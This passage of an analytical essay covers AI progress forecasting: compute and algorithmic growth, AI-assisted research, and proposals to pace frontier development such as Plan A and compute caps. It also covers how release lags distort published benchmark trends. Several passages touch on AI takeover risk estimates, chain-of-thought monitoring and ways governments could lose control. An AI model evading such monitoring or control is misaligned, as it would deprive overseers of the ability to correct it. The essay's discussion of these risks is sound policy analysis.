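Algorithms also improve, so developers could get more from the same chips. Most estimates put the gain at about three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Whitfill and his colleagues get about 3.5-fold a year from their own model, with a wide confidence interval. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all stages of training combined.

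If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI progress less. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of training compute would reduce its annual growth to 2.24-fold and that of effective compute to about 7.8-fold. The horizon's growth rate would then fall by 28% rather than half, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 5.6 months.

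Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after they account for compute. This doesn't show that the progress would have happened with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and his co-authors discuss, found that improvements in pretraining methods helped large models much more than small ones. If that pattern holds, a developer whose training runs stopped growing would gain less from each new method. The pattern could also have arisen because researchers expected ever larger runs and looked for methods that work at large scale. They might find different methods if the growth stopped.

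It is also unclear how much algorithmic research depends on experimental compute. In separate work, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers could replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Developers spend heavily on experiments, but this may only mean that they had chips available.

### AI systems as researchers

Cunningham, Whitfill and seven co-authors drop the assumption that AI researchers contribute nothing. They ask under what conditions progress could keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. More capable models help find better algorithms, which in turn produce more capable models. Each round is faster than the last only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

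The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The second is the increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. The third is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm), which they put at 6.5. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

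Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still uncertain. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the real return below 9%.

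But the return was probably not the same at every point. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the recent return would be about 19%, well above the threshold. The nine economists think the return has been rising. So the calculation is weak evidence about what happens next, especially because it includes no models released after Opus 4.8.

AI also doesn't need to reach that threshold to offset a compute slowdown. In the example with fivefold growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve 7.8-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold to make up for the halving of compute's growth rate. That is a 64% increase in the algorithms' own growth rate, and it wouldn't need to sustain itself forever. The AI Futures Project interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic as showing that overall progress had sped up by about that much. But the ECI scores behind those findings don't separate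 the effect of better algorithms from that of extra chips.

Developers are using AI much more in research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer adds to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

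It is much less clear how much this speeds up discovery. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, who works at METR, one reader said faster coding let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI can't shorten, even instant coding would only double their output. The eightfold rise in code suggests either that other work can be shortened too, or that much of the extra code adds little.

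Staff surveys don't settle the question either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at judging their own speedup.

AI systems that do research also need chips, both to run and to carry out experiments. Dean expected a leading company in 2027 to use 5–10% of its compute to run these systems and 35% for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding more of these systems would mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

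AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI improves just one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the run would still use half as much as before. Progress would speed up and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process as well.

Growth also depends on generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that runaway growth towards infinity requires this time to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is difficult when training runs last months. But growth can still be faster than exponential if generation time doesn't shrink that way, and that would be more than enough to outweigh a compute slowdown.

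In a note on their paper, published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI research could become self-amplifying before anyone saw faster progress. METR had more access to Anthropic than almost any other outsider but still found the limits hard to identify. According to Globaia, METR's view of the limits changed several times during its investigation.

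### Revenue that outran the plans

The lead-time argument depends on investors being unsure of their returns. In 2026 the returns came sooner than most people expected. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI, according to You and Bye. A company that withholds its best model weakens this loop to the extent that it loses sales.

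The spending plan behind the 2033 forecast dates from September 2025, before most of this growth. If revenue keeps beating expectations, companies can order factories and power plants earlier, though money can't shorten a factory's construction by much once work has begun. The slowdown in the spending plan may then come later or be smaller.

The combined revenue figures mix different measures, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also have slowed during 2026, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye think the surge could be a one-off effect of coding agents becoming good enough, much as ChatGPT caused a surge in 2023 that later faded.

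Investors still provide most of the developers' money, so if they lost confidence, compute spending could fall even while sales were rising. The size of the economy also eventually limits growth. If the revenue of the leading AI companies tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable forecast. Either growth will slow before then, or AI will have changed the economy so much that today's limits no longer apply.

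Developers can be short of chips despite all this revenue. In June, Epoch AI reported an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. When demand outgrows supply, developers can charge more, but they have fewer chips left for experiments. Capacity for serving AI agents may be growing somewhat faster than the June estimate for chips overall. It rose 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's newer measure, which also counts memory and the links between chips.

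### Export controls as a limit on one country

An export control on chips limits the supply of one country's developers but not that of their foreign competitors. In Whitfill and his colleagues' model, it reduces both C and E. If a control left developers with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had, and their compute then kept growing threefold a year, they would stay one year behind where they would have been. If the control also slowed that growth, the gap would widen every year.

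The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls, so the controls explain only part of this difference.

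Smuggling weakens the limit on Chinese companies' access to chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries or copy published methods.

If compute triples each year, a sevenfold gap equals almost two years of growth. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. This is limited evidence, since it covers one model in one field and national totals are a poor guide to how much compute Z.ai had. Still, the comparison suggests that developers can make up a good part of a compute disadvantage when someone else has already worked out how to build a capability.

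The companies furthest ahead are American, so this control doesn't directly slow them. It might even speed them up slightly by leaving more chips for American buyers. A cap on compute in every leading country would affect the same inputs, but it would leave no unrestricted competitor whose methods the others could copy.

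## The view that agreed limits can slow development itself

Far more people recommend the paced path than predict it. Elon Musk, for example, endorsed Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which is closer to selective exposure.

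Supporters of limits argue that governments would have relatively few places to watch. A handful of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips end up in large data centres that are hard to hide. More than 1,000 employees of the leading developers have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

### A deal between the United States and China

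The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Without the delay, developers in the scenario would have built it in 2030. The group calls this "Plan A" and says it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) likewise calls it a wish list.

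*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan's opening steps. The United States and China agree to pause research that makes AI more capable, and each publicly declares its computing infrastructure. All new training then stops, probably with equipment that lets inspectors confirm that chips are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes at a slower pace.

Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would check that it did. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the chip rules. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. In a podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan,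 said that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centres large enough to declare. He said the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Companies would have to publish the methods they use in data centres that train frontier models, while data centres serving customers would stay private. Publication would let outsiders check for dangerous practices and help other companies catch up, which is a goal of the plan. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development again once AI outperformed top human experts. They would continue only once they knew how to control more capable AI, so the pause could last indefinitely.

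Most people would still see rapid change during the slowdown. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. A forecaster therefore could not detect the slowdown by looking for a quiet period in AI products.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is incomplete, because it explains at length how governments would monitor computing power but gives no procedures for making decisions. Those procedures would matter most after the first pause, when somebody has to decide when training may resume, how fast it may go and whether a company's safety evidence is good enough. The two governments could easily disagree about all three.

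### Limits that the United States could set alone

The same group, AI Futures Project, later proposed limits that would need no foreign agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, which the group describes as tentative and worked out in less than a week. All four would apply to American frontier developers and cover their unreleased models.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still prepare training data in advance and make existing models cheaper to run.

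The next option divides each company's computing power. At least 70% would have to serve outside customers and at least 25% would have to go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also be barred from training on customers' data or buying data made by outside AI systems, because otherwise a friendly customer could do some of their research for them.

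Safety research is difficult to tell apart from other AI research, so auditors would mostly check that companies had published the results and code. Because of this publication rule, a company that used its safety allowance to improve its products would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

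A fixed share may delay progress without permanently slowing it. In the model by Whitfill and his colleagues, progress depends on the growth of computing power. If a company's total computing power kept tripling every year, but it had to cut the share used to improve its AI models from half to 5%, it would fall about 2.1 years behind in that model and then return to its old pace. To keep slowing progress, the government would have to keep tightening the shares. The proposal allows for this by having auditors measure unreleased models on something like the ECI and the government adjust the minimums.

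Kokotajlo has also mentioned a milder split, with 80% for customers and 20% for all research and development. That would allow up to four times as much capability work as the 5% in the group's example.

The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, a nine-month-old model would have about a fifth of the newest model's horizon. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research and a large effect if AI were speeding it up dangerously. It might also reverse the release lag, since customers could use a new model before the company's own researchers could.

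A commenter on AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that it would be hard to define when a model had finished training. Developers often keep training a model after its first release, so the nine months could start at several points.

The last option is for the government to limit risk directly, by setting a maximum chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that chance. In the group's example, companies going at full speed take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% risk of an AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group translates the 40% into roughly 1% a month with three leading companies.

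That monthly figure depends heavily on how long the transition takes. If 1% applies to each of the three companies, the combined risk is about 42% over 18 months but about 60% over 30 months. A slowdown that added a year would therefore need a stricter monthly limit to keep the total risk the same. The assessors would also have to estimate such risks to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody has shown that they can.

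The group estimates that limits in the United States would delay AI development by about a year at most unless China adopted similar ones. China is four to eight months behind in capability, but it would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models and methods. The group's members are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can automate coding, but they disagree about whether to impose them now. Their median forecasts for when AI can automate coding fall between 2027 and 2030.

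### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models, although "progress will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his main reason: if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time to make AI follow human intentions more reliably, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, though he doesn't predict that they will get the extra time.

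His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Evaluators make it possible to check a limit, but they don't slow development by themselves, and the companies have yet to agree on a limit. The three steps don't specify a rate of progress, a way to measure it or a starting date. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

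*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, added principles for legislation and a list of voluntary actions by Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Amodei presents his five main elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Zvi doubts Amodei's assumption that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If Zvi is right, an extra year or two would not be enough.

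Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit tied to capability. On 6 September he wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making AI act as people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

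In his post of 22 November, published by OpenAI, he proposes setting the limit in log-perplexity and other measures. Developers would stay below it until they reached a milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They could then set another limit further on.

Pachocki chose a measure of pretraining because he thinks new and surprising abilities mostly come from that stage. He also thinks AI could begin producing a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve fast enough to keep up. A limit on pretraining would take effect before a dangerous ability existed. But developers could still make a model below the limit much more capable through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, unless the "other measures" covered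 those too.

The proposal leaves developers to agree on the level of the limit and the exact milestone. It also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. The end of the pause would depend on progress in monitoring rather than a set date, so the pause might last a few weeks or many years.

| Proposal | Whom it limits | What it measures | Who checks | Time gained |
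|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Companies in the US and China, later in other countries | Location and use of chips; published research | Governments, including rivals | About 10 years |
| US limits | American frontier developers | Shares of computing power, age of models or estimated risk | Auditors inside companies | About a year |
| Amodei's steps | Developers in democracies, later elsewhere | Safety practices and an undefined rate of progress | Evaluators inside companies | Perhaps a year or two |
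| Pachocki's limit | Frontier developers | Log-perplexity and other measures | Unspecified | Until a monitoring milestone |

### How long a cap on computing power would hold

Better algorithms make a limit on training compute less effective, unless finding them takes so much compute that the limit slows that research too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much compute researchers had needed to find better algorithms in the past.

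Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The original experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, ran on a single machine with eight chips that are now obsolete.

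He then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under various caps on computing power. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing them could still take a lot of hardware. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

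This result gives every innovation equal weight, but the more expensive half may have contributed most of the improvement, so a strict cap could preserve less than half of all progress. In the discussion of Plan A under AI Futures Project's announcement, one supporter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. That could be true even if half of all innovations started on small machines.

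The study also leaves out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, so the research used more computing power than it estimates. But researchers under a cap would probably use their computers more carefully and so need less. The study covers only pretraining and excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Caps may become more effective as research needs more compute. Among innovations that needed substantial training, the number of operations used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could slow research, even though it would be only a tenth to a hundredth of the resources developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

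In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He starts from the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set number of operations, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research.

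The treaty works only if training advanced models requires large, visible clusters of chips. Distributed training makes this less true because developers can train one model across many small clusters, each of which might be legal on its own. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size or looking for suspicious internet traffic. Each response would mean monitoring more people, and a skilled opponent might still get around it.

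Algorithmic progress weakens the limit even if no chips are diverted. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a government set its cap at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today, developers could build that model under the cap after about 25 months at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast one. Halving the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale would double both periods. Under these assumptions, a fixed cap delays the model by between about half a year and four years, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap.

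Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The number of researchers who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so inspectors could interview them and notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. But these checks would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments therefore have to monitor far more computers. They can't undo the training either, because no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett lists 15 ways to lose control and considers only four of them reversible. He also sees no clear warning sign that a government is about to run out of time.

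### Secret projects and broken agreements

Plan A would make frontier research public, whereas the treaty that Barnett builds on would restrict research that makes AI generally more capable. One critic commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open publication would eventually give everyone an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware.

Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers can tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support. Plan A would also try to slow algorithmic research directly. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, large jumps in efficiency on modest hardware have historically been rare. That is reasonable evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about the many AI researchers that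 would eventually exist under Plan A.

If inspectors from each country worked in the other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm discovered there. Each could then run it in secret on a small number of chips. The agreement would survive only if both governments feared the technology enough not to use it.

Kokotajlo is less worried about covert projects that need a lot of hardware. He thinks one running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the legal, published projects. His argument is plausible while the legal projects keep advancing, because they would have far more chips and anyone could use their methods. It is weaker during a complete pause, when even a slow secret project could overtake everyone else. That risk grows the longer the pause lasts, which is one reason the authors don't recommend a permanent pause. They also expect a permanent pause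 to collapse eventually.

The end of an agreement could be more dangerous than having no agreement. Companies would keep building data centres while training was limited, and if the agreement collapsed they could suddenly use all of them for research. Kokotajlo thinks they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. At the 2.25-fold annual growth that Dean forecast for the world's AI compute, a tenfold increase would take less than three years.

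Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this should most worry people who expect a shortage of chips to prevent runaway AI progress. The agreement could remove that shortage and so cause the rapid acceleration it was meant to prevent. People who already think runaway progress is almost certain to end in disaster would lose little if it happened faster.

Plan A would let the United States and China disable each other's new computers. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, and China would build in Canada. American chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. If either side broke the agreement, the other could shut down or destroy the new machines without attacking its rival's territory.

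Such an agreement requires two governments that are too suspicious to accept each other's word about a training run, yet cooperative enough to let a rival switch off much of their computing power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that inspections also depend on trust, since each side must accept the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the other's first declaration of its chips. He also notes that the project's own assessment lists essential work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

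Supporters can point to the Cold War. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other. Kokotajlo thinks governments have another reason to cooperate on AI, because AI could turn against the country that built it, whereas nuclear weapons are unlikely to go off by themselves. But a reader of the US proposal observed that the American agency for such inspections was created only in 1988, after decades of negotiation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, which would at least let inspection methods develop before a treaty depended on them.

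### Legal authority and political support

AI Futures Project says the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need congressional approval. A commenter on its post raised a detailed legal objection, saying that no existing law mentions shares of computing power or caps on capability.

The government would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court recently ruled that the Emergency Powers Act does not authorise peacetime tariffs, so judges might also reject a new use of it against AI research. The Defense Production Act exists mainly to increase factory output, and using it to restrict data centres would be equally novel. If Congress had to pass a new law and an agency then had to write the rules, the reader expected the process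 to take four to six years. If that process started in late 2026, the limits would become enforceable between late 2030 and late 2032, after the group's median dates for automated coding.

Other readers replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the executive had already given orders to AI companies in 2026. The export-control order against Fable 5 partly supports them, but it covered access to a finished model and lasted less than three weeks. A rule about how American staff use their company's own chips would need a different legal basis, and auditors would have to enforce it for years.

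Those auditors' access would need legal protection too. METR's close access to Anthropic was voluntary, and a company can withdraw such access just when an audit begins to threaten its plans. Banks, by contrast, cannot legally turn examiners away.

So far neither government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That criticism has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Those restrictions might protect the lead that allows the United States to slow down alone, but they make China less likely to join it.

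### The chance of a binding limit

Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The estimate comes from people who want the plan to succeed and have spent much of a year on it, so it is unlikely to be too pessimistic. It also isn't very stable, since Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Lawfare why he had already changed his mind about how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

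The range covers an international deal but not weaker limits. A US law that reserved part of each company's computing power for customers would be binding but would hardly count as something like Plan A. The chance of any binding limit must therefore be higher than the chance of Plan A, though the most likely limits would also delay development the least.

A conditional forecast gives one date if the policy is in place and another if it is not. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, provided an early example at a 2023 workshop.

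Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A 5–20% chance of that ten-year delay makes the average arrival date six months to two years later. The median moves much less, to the date by which the forecaster would otherwise have given superintelligence a 53–63% chance of arriving. So a forecaster can strongly recommend Plan A, believe it would work and still publish almost the same median as someone who has never considered it.

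## Can published results tell slower progress from later release?

Public scores would rise more slowly if AI development were limited or if developers waited longer to release their models. Anyone who sees only the released models would find it very hard to tell these two causes apart.

### The release lag as an equation

Let C(t) be the score of the existing frontier at time t. Let L(t) be the release lag, here the age of the best capability that the public can use at that time. The score of the public frontier is then

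P(t) = C(t − L(t))

If the lag is three months, today's best public score equals the best score that existed anywhere three months ago. The chain rule gives the rate at which the public score rises:

P′(t) = C′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))

A prime marks a rate of change. The first factor is the pace of progress when a developer first had today's public capability. The second depends on whether the lag is changing. If the lag is constant, this factor is 1, and the public trend has the right slope but runs late. If the lag grows by half a month every month, the public sees only half a month of progress each month, so the public score rises at half the real pace.

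The next table illustrates this with invented scores. In the first case, the existing frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year while the lag grows from two months to eight. In the second, the existing frontier rises by 7.5 points a year and the lag stays at two months.

| Month | Published score in both cases | Existing frontier if the lag grows | Existing frontier if progress is slower |
|---|---|---|---|
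| 0 | 157.5 | 160 | 158.75 |
| 6 | 161.25 | 167.5 | 162.5 |
| 12 | 165 | 175 | 166.25 |

The published score rises by 7.5 points in both cases. By the end of the year, the best existing systems in the two cases are 8.75 points apart, which is seven months of progress at the faster rate. Nobody could detect this difference from the published scores alone.

Suppose the lag in the first case then shrinks from eight months back to two over half a year. The existing frontier gains another 7.5 points and reaches 182.5, but the public score climbs from 165 to 180, a rate of 30 points a year. A forecaster who watched only the public scores would think progress had quadrupled, from 7.5 points a year to 30, when it had not changed. Over the full 18 months, the public score rises by 22.5 points, or 15 a year, which is the true rate.

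While a developer withholds the only model that would advance the public frontier, the public score stays flat and the lag grows by a day every day. If access then opens on a single day, the public score jumps. For example, if the lag falls from eight months to two overnight, the score rises by 7.5 points, even though no one developed a better model that day.

Measuring progress over a longer period reduces the error caused by a change in release lag. A six-month change distorts a one-year slope by half, but a four-year slope by only an eighth. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year covers about two years. If the lag grew by three months in that time, the best existing models, released or not, improved by 16 points a year.

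A growing release lag can also hide an acceleration. If progress across the whole existing frontier sped up 1.9-fold, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, and the lag grew by about 5.7 months a year, the public trend would not change.

Real scores also rise in steps, and they can stay flat for much longer than a few months. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The public record was flat for most of that year, then rose faster than before. So even a flat year doesn't show that progress has slowed. Forecasters need direct information about unreleased models, either how good they are or when they were finished.

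### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, so outsiders could compare a restricted model with the trend. Anthropic made the comparison too, by fitting a line to its models' scores on its own version of the ECI and letting the slope change at one chosen model. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when the slope changed at Claude Opus 4.5. Moving the change to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before the Mythos announcement, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or about 4.3 times as fast.

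An analysis posted online that spring took the second figure, 4.3, literally and calculated that Anthropic had made about 8.6 months of progress in two months. Its writer still thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, and the 4.3 depends almost entirely on that one model. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 is at about 153 and Mythos Preview is at about 161, a gain that would have taken about six months at the earlier rate.

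Anthropic's scoring scale also has limitations. The company started from Epoch AI's code and public data but added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. The chart also shows only Anthropic's models, which makes catching up with competitors look like a leap. Opus 4.6 was slightly behind OpenAI's best model when it came out.

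*How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, estimates where Mythos Preview would fall on the public scale used to compare models. It uses Epoch's published code and the benchmark results in Anthropic's report.

| Method | Estimated score | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that Epoch already uses | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| One flawed coding benchmark replaced, several others added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
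| Anthropic's score converted to Epoch's scale | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Anthropic's own index, Anthropic models only | Not comparable | 5 to 7 | Not given |

Two of the three ranges on the public scale include zero, so Mythos Preview may have been exactly on trend. The flawed benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, shows how a trend in a single test can mislead. Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend there, mostly because public scores had hardly moved for nearly a year. It scored 93.9%, although OpenAI had found at least 16.4% of the problems invalid, which would put the highest fair score at about 83.6%. Among the sounder benchmarks, it did best on SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead, but Anthropic's own checks suggest that it may have memorised some of those solutions.

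Anthropic cited cybersecurity as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview, but the model's lead over the trend was even smaller in that area. Across several pooled tests, Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and the publicly available GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions a related point from sceptics, that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

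Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, also argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI. He relied on a graph by Naam, which is fairly weak evidence on its own. Naam reportedly had Claude convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, and the graph's score for at least one older model doesn't match Epoch's. But the more careful recalculation in *How good is Mythos?* supports much the same conclusion.

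Even a lead of one or two months may come from the choice of dates. *How good is Mythos?* notes that it dates Mythos Preview by its announcement and every other model by its general release, so part of the lag in the equation is missing only for Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the comparable public model, came out 63 days after the announcement. If Mythos Preview were dated by Fable 5's release, it would be on the trend or about a month behind it. OpenAI's o3 would also look further ahead if it were dated by its announcement, because OpenAI showed its results months before releasing it. Epoch AI lists it under its release date of 16 April 2025.

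Epoch AI's list of record-setting models omits Mythos Preview. It goes from GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 in March, to GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 on 23 April, and then to Fable 5 in June. Epoch gives no reason there, but it seems to count models from general release, which Mythos Preview never had. For example, the list dates GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, when OpenAI ended the model's limited preview. Epoch also warns that developers may cherry-pick their own results, so it tries to balance them with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which is difficult when few outsiders can run a model. On the estimates in the table, Mythos Preview would have held the record for only 16 days, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

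The gap between Anthropic's restricted and public models was clearer. Nine days after announcing the restricted Mythos Preview, the company publicly released Claude Opus 4.7. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was one point above the company's earlier trend line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Anyone who followed only Anthropic's public models would have seen steady progress, while the company already had a model about four months further along.

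The catch-up jump came in June. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 157.7 on Epoch's index, and 12 days later Fable 5 scored 162.5. That raised Anthropic's best public score by about four months' worth of progress. The record for all developers rose by only 0.8 points, because OpenAI had already released a model that scored nearly as high. So Mythos Preview is better evidence of a release lag at Anthropic than of faster progress across the industry.

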